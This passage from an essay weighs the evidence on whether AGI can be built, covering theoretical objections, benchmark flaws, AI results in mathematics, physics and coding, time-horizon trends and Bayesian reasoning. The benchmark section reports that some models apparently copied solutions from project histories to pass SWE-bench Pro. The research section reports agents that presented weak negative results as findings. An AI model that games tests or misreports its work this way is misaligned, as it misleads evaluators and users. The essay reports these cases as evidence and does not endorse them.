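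The same article claimed that such programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, for example with the words shuffled. The models learned real English more easily, so they have some bias towards the kind of language people use.

Models in 2025 still needed enormous amounts of text for their initial training, but developers had found ways to improve them without more human examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by having it practise problems with checkable answers, without showing it worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. An AGI has to do human tasks, but it doesn't have to learn them from as little data as a child does. The objection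 therefore matters most for work that people have rarely written down and that a computer can't check, such as nursing.

**No learning after deployment.** People get better at a new job by doing it. Developers usually freeze a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so ordinary use doesn't change them. One reason is that training a network on new material can make it forget what it learned before. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it rapidly forgot the old sums as it learned the new ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview that an intelligent system has to keep learning from what happens to it, and that language models don't.

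Developers have worked around this problem more than they have solved it. By 2025 several models could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or about seven or eight novels, so a user could supply a company's manuals and the history of a project. Models could also save notes for later sessions, and developers used records of past work to train the next version. Those methods cover much of what a new employee has to learn, but they may not be enough for skills that come with practice, since reading a colleague's notes is rarely as useful as a month of doing the job. This objection seems the most serious of the three, because success at long tasks doesn't answer it.

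### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | Premise it depends on | Strength of "possible" under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Acting in a changing world takes a model that nobody can obtain | Buildable |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst possible data | Buildable, but only by learning from human behaviour |
| Compounding errors | Models can't correct their own mistakes | Reachable by current methods |
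| Data-hungry learning | Nothing can replace missing human examples | Reachable by current methods |
| No learning after deployment | Notes and retraining can't replace practice | Reachable by current methods |

None of these is an argument that AGI is physically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith come closest, claiming that "no machine will ever achieve" AGI, but their reason is that people can't obtain the models, and they accept that their view is compatible with brain simulation being possible in principle.

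Van Rooij and colleagues present their conclusion as applying to any attempt to remake human minds, but even a repaired version of their theorem would be narrower. It wouldn't cover brain emulation, which copies a brain's cells and connections instead of inferring an algorithm from what people do. It also wouldn't cover a machine that learns from whether its own actions succeed, as R1-Zero did.

The objections to current methods are the easiest to test and the most likely to go out of date. A person could accept all three and still be confident that engineers will build AGI with a method that learns continuously from less data.

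## What direct evidence would be, and what there is

Arguments from the brain or from evolution use facts about nature to support conclusions about machines. Direct evidence comes from artificial systems themselves, or from a method of building them that somebody understands. This evidence would be just as strong if humans were special.

The clearest direct evidence would be a machine that people had tested on the whole range of human cognitive tasks and that could do almost all of them. A method whose results improve predictably would also count. An engineer who has built bridges of 100, 200 and 400 metres in the same way has good reason to think that one of 500 metres will stand. Understanding the mechanism well enough to predict success would be evidence too. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated from the physics of fission that an atomic bomb could work, five years before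 anyone exploded one.

Nobody has made a calculation like that for intelligence. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at UC San Diego, as saying of today's language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought. Cammarata's example was a unit in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a similar V shape. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) also reports an estimate by a sceptic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Brain emulation could work without a full explanation, because it copies a mechanism that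 already works, but nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The direct evidence in 2026 is therefore about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

### One success and many failures

A single working AGI would prove that the laws of nature allow AGI and that engineers can build it. If its developers had used today's training methods, it would also prove that those methods can produce AGI. No number of failures could prove that AGI is impossible, because the next attempt might use a different design. That would take a general result covering every design, like Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

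Failures to build AGI are still some evidence that it can't be built, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether the question is about current methods or any method. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods can reach AGI, and that if they can, each year of work has a 20% chance of success. Ten years of failure would then have a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, if current methods can reach AGI, and would be certain if they can't. The person's confidence should fall from 50% to about 10%. Suppose they also think there is a 50% chance that AGI can be built by some method, and that if it can, each year has a 1% chance of success. The same ten years of failure would lower that confidence only to 47%.

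A success is decisive only if people can recognise it, and they disagree about whether one has already happened.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Bergen and David Danks concluded in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are generally intelligent. They use the definition of AGI used here, and they judge machines by what the machines say and do, which is also how people judge whether a colleague understands the work. Their principle, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

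According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three rising levels:

- *Turing-test level:* basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level:* gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level:* revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say that the best models already meet the first two levels, and that the third is more than we ask of people, since few humans reach it. For the first level, they could point to a Turing test that other researchers at UC San Diego ran in March 2025. Interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

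Chen and colleagues warn against anthropocentric bias, but they use that warning differently from people who make the anti-anthropocentric argument. They want to judge machines and humans by the same standard, and they offer the machines' performance as evidence. Someone could accept that standard and still find that the machines fall short.

Several philosophers who commented on the *Daily Nous* page thought that Chen and colleagues had changed the standard. Chen and colleagues dismiss the objection that general intelligence requires a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied that they had defined AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without having AGI in their sense. On autonomy, Chen and colleagues compare language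 models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, which an oracle never has to do. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same.

These objections are partly about what "generally intelligent" means. A system that answers questions superbly but never moves or starts a task on its own could be generally intelligent in one reasonable sense and still be unable to do many human jobs. For the question of what engineers can build, which tasks the system can do matters more than whether it counts as generally intelligent.

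### Whether it matters how a system produces its answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection on the same page. A large enough look-up table, like Block's imaginary conversation machine, could answer any typed question, but Maudlin says no one would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of good output. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they have ordinary brains and no hidden telephone. Similarly, Maudlin says, a glance at a pear in a shop is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make fake pears. He argues that using such background knowledge to judge machines is proper reasoning from all the evidence, not bias.

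Likelihood ratios support Maudlin on this last point. Suppose 90% of people who know the law pass an exam, as do 5% of those who don't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of knowing the law. Now suppose a machine takes the exam after training on much of the internet, which may have included the questions and answers. If its chance of passing is 90% with knowledge of the law and 60% without, its pass has a ratio of only 1.5. An examiner can therefore treat the two results differently without being prejudiced against machines. The examiner can also set new questions, and if the machine passes those too, the ratio should rise towards the one for people.

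Maudlin goes further and says that no performance, however good, would be enough. This matters less for AGI as defined here, because a table that could do almost all human cognitive tasks would qualify whether or not it understood anything. But nobody could build such a table. With 30 possible characters, there are about 10<sup>1477</sup> different messages of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real system that copes with long, unfamiliar messages must work out its answers some other way.

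Maudlin grants that the table is too big to exist but says this doesn't matter, because language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being that big. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The table shows that output and intelligence are different in principle, but not which systems have both.

### Uneven abilities

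We often test a few of a person's abilities and assume the rest. An adult who can solve differential equations can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this inference is unreliable for machines. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes to make surprising mistakes in an area where it usually excels.

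Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a high score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that might go with that score in a person. They also conclude that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence. For example, researchers can make an image classifier give a wildly wrong label by altering a photograph in ways no human would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but don't lead us to conclude that people are stupid.

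They also doubt that anyone can rank intelligences on a single scale. A total score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and several weightings will be about equally reasonable. If this is right, a machine may never be "at human level" overall. It could be far above people in most respects and still lack an ability that every office worker has. People who wait for a machine with a humanlike pattern of abilities might then fail to notice how capable the existing ones are.

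This makes a claim of AGI harder to test, because examiners have to sample a wide range of tasks rather than generalize from a few. The words "almost all" in the definition allow some gaps but don't specify how many or how serious.

### When a test is faulty

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, partly because many of the tasks have leaked into the training data. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

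Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change a project's code to fix a fault or add a feature, and it succeeds if the code passes tests that the model hasn't seen. Landgrebe and Smith correctly cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that most of these flaws made models look worse than they were. OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name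 would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%, so the low ceiling on scores was partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

Contamination has the opposite effect and makes models look better. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got all three to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification code. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a setting that a later version of the software had introduced, and the hidden tests checked for that setting.

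OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23% on it at its release, though they add that it was designed to be harder. The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But in the same audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and it withdrew its recommendation.

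Engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587, so at least 105 of its passes must have been on tasks the engineers judged broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. Some models may also have cheated. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

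Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that any of this shows AGI is impossible. They write that a bad benchmark does not show that a capability is absent, "only that this instrument cannot establish its presence". Better evidence has to come from problems whose answers the system could not have copied.

### New results in mathematics, physics and software

An open problem in mathematics is close to an ideal test of this kind. No one knows the answer beforehand, so it can't be in the training data, and experts or a computer program can check a proof. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems. In November, researchers working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

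In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, an operation that computers constantly perform on tables of numbers. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The proof shows that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and no fewer. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so a system that merely repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong answer.

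AI has also solved a hard problem by working on it for days. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a startup's research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. This is evidence against the claim that small errors must ruin any long chain of reasoning.

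These successes don't mean that AI can solve every problem mathematicians give it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after release because of a sign error. That is an extraordinary result by human standards, but readers who see only the successes will overestimate how often the model succeeds. After a summer of AI company announcements, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. They wrote before the proofs of October and November 2026, and it is hard to argue that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less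 novel than it looks.

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues credited models with only the first two of their three levels. With the later proofs, AI has reached the third level in mathematics, though Chen and colleagues never thought general intelligence required that level. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reasoning, we should be slow to draw conclusions about other fields from this.

In a second case, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. The examiners first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions. It could not have memorised the problems, since they were unpublished. But they were well defined, so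 somebody else had already decided what to calculate.

AI agents, models that carry out many steps with little supervision, have rewritten very large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days under his supervision. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with most of the human work done by one engineer, who estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A rewrite is a long task, but the old program shows what the new one should do, so the agents can keep checking their work against it.

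### Scoring a machine against the definition

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, vision, hearing, speed and memory. Each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

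Developers have released much stronger models since then, so 57% is out of date, but the pattern is just what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. It also illustrates their complaint about totals. The same model, GPT-5, would score 44% if long-term memory storage counted for 30% instead of 10%, with the other nine abilities sharing the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage didn't count at all.

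Other researchers have tried to test how well machines handle problems unlike any they have seen. In 2019 François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues released a harder version in March 2025. The leading models at first scored below 10% on it, but by December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had scored above 50%.

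These scores are evidence against the view that language models only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence of a general ability to handle anything new, because developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect. For instance, OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, which had the same format as the test but different rules.

### Following the trend

Even if AI systems are not yet AGIs, steady improvement might show that the method will eventually produce one. The best-known measure of improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

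According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the best models doubling every four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from an eight-hour working day to a 2,000-hour working year in about eight doublings, or less than three years.

Other people have checked the measure and found that the speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and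 found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore increase from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published figures for how their models perform on internal company tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on this internal work with estimates based on METR's benchmark. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

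If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam says the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast would not give a forecast for real work. In the bridge example, the engineer could predict the next span because it was the same kind of structure as the earlier ones. It is not clear that a year of managing a project is the same kind of task as a day of programming, only longer.

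### Work without an answer key

Developers have made their fastest progress where a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A program can reward a correct proof or code that passes its tests, but it can't easily reward a good choice of research topic, because it might take years to find out whether the choice was good.

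Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether it can automate AI research give a misleading picture because they use tasks that a computer can mark.

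Part of their evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with a larger group. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two research teams with unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the teams' findings. The original researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

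The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human teams had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with time left and more than half their budget unspent, and they exceeded the length limit. The human reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. When one of the experiments was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software setup, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

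Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, while the agents had six days. Most educated adults couldn't write a publishable AI paper in six days or six months, so failing to do so doesn't distinguish the agents from a typical human. Some of their particular mistakes do, because a competent assistant with clear instructions, spare time and a list of faults will usually follow the instructions and try to fix the faults.

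METR looked for the same weakness in its November 2026 update, which also covers stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models are getting better at open-ended work too, so the gap can grow only because they are improving faster at work that can be checked.

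AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This is compatible with the two rejected papers, because people can choose the questions and recognise the dead ends while AI does most of the engineering.

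Earlier tests give another reason not to judge research by its first stage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes experiments with models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. But after experts carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. In other tests from the same period, agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with short time limits but did worse than them with long ones.

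AI's record on physical work is also uneven. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so machines can handle some demanding physical tasks. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI still struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to match people's manual dexterity. Driving is one job with a few controls, while a nurse or an electrician handles hundreds of different objects in cramped and unfamiliar places. Landgrebe and Smith claim that much of this practical skill operates below consciousness and that no suitable training data could ever exist for it. The first claim is plausible, but the second overlooks the possibility that a robot could collect data by practising, as people do.

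### Which parts of the definition machines meet

At the end of 2026 the evidence differs greatly between kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Evidence by December 2026 | Whether machines match people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, reading and writing | GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025; GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing | Yes, for most purposes |
| Problems with checkable answers | Famous theorems proved; 49 of 50 physics calculations correct | Yes, and better than nearly everyone |
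| Programming from a clear specification | Rewrites of more than 500,000 lines | Yes, with some supervision |
| Open-ended projects that need judgement | Two research papers rejected; test design "borderline above the bar" | Disputed |
| Learning a job over months | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories; notes and retraining partly make up for this | Disputed |
| Skilled physical work | Good driving, weaker dexterity | Not in general, and people disagree about whether it counts |

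Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can stress the first three rows and say that nobody is good at everything. A single educated adult can't prove famous theorems or translate half a million lines of code in 11 days, and Chen and colleagues are right that we don't normally require this before calling a person intelligent. Someone who thinks it hasn't can point out that ordinary adults do learn on the job, notice when a plan is failing and follow instructions for weeks. So many kinds of work need those abilities that a machine without them would fall short of "almost all", however good it was at the rest.

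On the evidence so far, the second view fits the definition better. But it relies on the fourth and fifth rows, which have few published tests, mostly of models that developers have already replaced. An employer could provide better evidence by giving an AI system a remote job for a year, such as running a small charity's accounts and correspondence. The system would get the same training and supervision as a new employee, and colleagues would compare its work with that of people in similar jobs. If it did as well as they did in a wide range of such jobs, the only large dispute left would be whether AGI must also be able to do physical work.

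## How to weigh the principle against specific evidence

A person can believe that humans are not special and also know that reviewers rejected both research papers that AI agents wrote. Bayes' rule can combine the general belief with the specific finding, but only if the person first decides which claim to evaluate.

### Choosing the claim, then the prior

The claim has to specify how strong a sense of "possible" it uses. Someone could consistently give AGI a 98% probability of being physically possible, an 80% probability of being buildable, and a 50% probability of being reachable by current methods. (These numbers and those in the worked examples below are only illustrations.) Giving 60% to "buildable" and 70% to "reachable by current methods" would be a mistake, because anything current methods can reach is buildable.

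Evidence about one strength of the claim also affects the others. If researchers showed that current methods cannot reach AGI, the person would have to discard the 50 percentage points they had given to that case. Of the remaining 50 points, 30 are for AGI being buildable in some other way, so the probability that it is buildable falls from 80% to 60%. The probability that it is physically possible falls only from 98% to 96%.

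The next step is to set a prior, which the principle of mediocrity can inform. Because people disagree about how much to trust the principle, several priors are worth trying. The last step is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each specific finding.

| Prior | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 0.1% |
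| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 8% |

Before the evidence, the most and least confident of these people are 80 percentage points apart. Afterwards they are about 8 points apart, whichever way the evidence went. So how much people trust the principle affects their estimates a lot when they have little other evidence, but only slightly once they have strong evidence. The remaining difference can still matter for some decisions, since a government might prepare for something with an 8% chance and ignore something with a 0.1% chance.

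The principle is much weaker evidence than this. In the earlier example, the absence of any known barrier favoured AGI being buildable by a ratio of only 1.19.

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of doing as well as people in the year-long trial in remote jobs in 2027 if current methods can reach AGI, and a 0.2% chance if they can't. Success would then have a ratio of 100. Failure would have a ratio of only about 0.8, because it is likely in both cases, and would lower a 50% probability to about 44%. A ratio of 1/100 might come from an experiment showing that human reasoning depends on a quantum process that no ordinary computer can approximate.

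Nobody can measure most of these ratios, and Norton's objection to turning ignorance into probabilities still applies to the prior. But people who have to make decisions often have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on the risks of AI, points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Rough numbers at least help identify which assumption a conclusion depends on. If changing one ratio from 2 to 5 changes the answer a lot, that ratio is the one to investigate.

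### An impossibility argument that may be unsound

Some evidence takes the form of an argument that AGI cannot be built, which a reader may find fairly persuasive but not certain. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to account for this kind of doubt in scientific reports about possible disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A reported one in a billion chance of disaster assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

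The same reasoning works for a claim that something is completely impossible. Let *s* be the chance that the argument against AGI is sound, and *p* the probability that AGI is buildable if the argument fails. If the argument is sound, the probability is zero, so

P(buildable) = *s* × 0 + (1 − *s*) × *p* = (1 − *s*) × *p*

Someone who gives Landgrebe and Smith's argument a 10% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the chance that AGI can be built at 75%, should lower that estimate to 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%.

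| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability that AGI is buildable, if *p* is 75% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 0.75% |

So a reader can think AGI is probably buildable without completely refuting an impossibility argument, but they can't ignore the argument just because they have found a weakness in it. To put the probability that AGI is buildable below 10%, they would have to be at least 87% sure that the argument is sound.

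Ord and colleagues suggest estimating *s* by splitting an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the theory is the standard mathematics of ergodic processes. The model is their claim that a machine would need an adequate mathematical description of human life to be intelligent, which is the part their critics attack. If the theory has a 99% chance of being right, the model 10% and the calculations 98%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.98, or just under 10%. Nearly all the doubt is about the model, so checking the mathematics again would be a waste of time.

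Even an argument with no visible flaw doesn't warrant 100% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite one statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that the top journals receive. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Proof-checking software can now catch nearly every slip in a formal proof, but it cannot check whether the formal problem is a fair description of the human mind.

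The theory can also turn out to be incomplete in a way nobody suspected. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through rock to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. An argument that "known" mathematics can't model intelligence could fail in the same way.

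A second impossibility argument can lower the probability further, but how much depends on whether the two could fail for the same reason. Take the narrower claim that engineers can build AGI by training machines on records of human behaviour, and suppose again that its probability is 75% if no impossibility argument is sound. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem and Landgrebe and Smith's argument would each rule this out if sound. If each has a 10% chance of being sound and the two are independent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 61%. But both would fail if human behaviour turned out to be regular enough to learn. If they are either both sound or both unsound, the second argument doesn't lower the probability further, and it stays at 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%.

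Arguments that AGI *can* be built should also be discounted for the chance that they are unsound. If someone is 90% sure that Chalmers's emulation argument is sound, and would otherwise give AGI a 75% chance of being buildable, they should be 97.5% sure that it can be built, not 100%.

### Counting the brain only once

Suppose three friends tell you that the library is closed. Their reports are three pieces of evidence if each friend tried the door, but only one if they all read the same notice.

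People who argue that AGI is possible can easily count the human brain as evidence more than once. They may argue that humans are probably typical, then that the brain proves matter can be intelligent, then that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. All three arguments rely on the fact that human brains exist. If someone gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 8, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. If the three together provide only as much evidence as one of them, the combined ratio should be 2, which raises the probability to only 67%.

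The correct rule for two facts is

combined ratio = ratio for the first fact × ratio for the second, given the first

To work out the second ratio, you ask how surprising the second fact would be if you already knew the first. Anyone who knows that the brain is a natural organ already expects it to have evolved, whether or not machines can be intelligent, so the fact that it evolved has a ratio close to 1. The problem-solving of crows and octopuses and the cost of mapping a fly's brain could have turned out differently, so these findings can add evidence.

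The results of AI research also overlap. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 mathematics problems, but the first few proofs are enough to show that it is very good at proofs. After that, we should expect more proofs, so each new one adds little evidence that a machine could run a hospital ward. Sceptics can overcount in the same way if they treat a hundred mistakes with a single cause as a hundred objections.

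Opinions can also repeat evidence that has already been counted. If the mathematical results persuade a well-known forecaster, and someone cites both the results and the forecaster, much of the evidence behind the forecaster's opinion is counted twice.

### When the principle stops mattering

An old oven often runs hot, so an oven's age is some evidence that a cake will burn. Suppose you then put a reliable thermometer inside and find that it stays at 180°C. The age of the oven no longer helps you predict what will happen to the cake, because it mattered only through the temperature, which you now know. Statisticians say that the temperature *screens off* the age:

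P(burns | temperature, age) = P(burns | temperature)

The age is still a fact and it was reasonable to consider it earlier. It just has nothing left to contribute.

General principles often lose their relevance like this when somebody investigates the particular case. In Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a draft from 2026, the two philosophers argue on Copernican grounds that minds could exist in chemistries unlike ours. Someone who had only that principle might expect to find living things built on silicon instead of carbon, since there would seem to be no reason for carbon to be special. But Pober and Schwitzgebel accept a finding by chemists that such life is "almost certainly impossible". Silicon atoms form long chains only at extremely low temperatures, while the units that would have to make up the chains form only at high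 ones. (This concerns the chemistry of living cells and has no bearing on silicon computer chips.)

The chemists' finding leaves open the possibility that life with a carbon backbone could use silicon in a smaller role, perhaps in sulfuric acid instead of water. Researchers have already got bacteria to make silicon-carbon bonds. So the general principle remains useful only for chemistries that nobody has worked out.

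Mathematics has gone through a similar change. In 2020 someone might have argued that human mathematicians are nothing special, so a machine should be able to prove important theorems. Machines have now done so, and the argument is no longer needed. People still misuse the principle when a specific finding is unwelcome. For example, the agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's experiment abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A defender of the principle might answer that there is nothing magical about human persistence. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks no machine could ever persist with a project, but it doesn't help predict whether the next agent will. The experiment, the way developers train agents and the record of earlier versions are much better guides.

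A sceptic can also make this mistake by responding to a machine's correct proof with the general observation that computers only follow instructions. That observation may once have been evidence about whether machines could produce proofs, but the proof has made it irrelevant.

### Who has to name a mechanism

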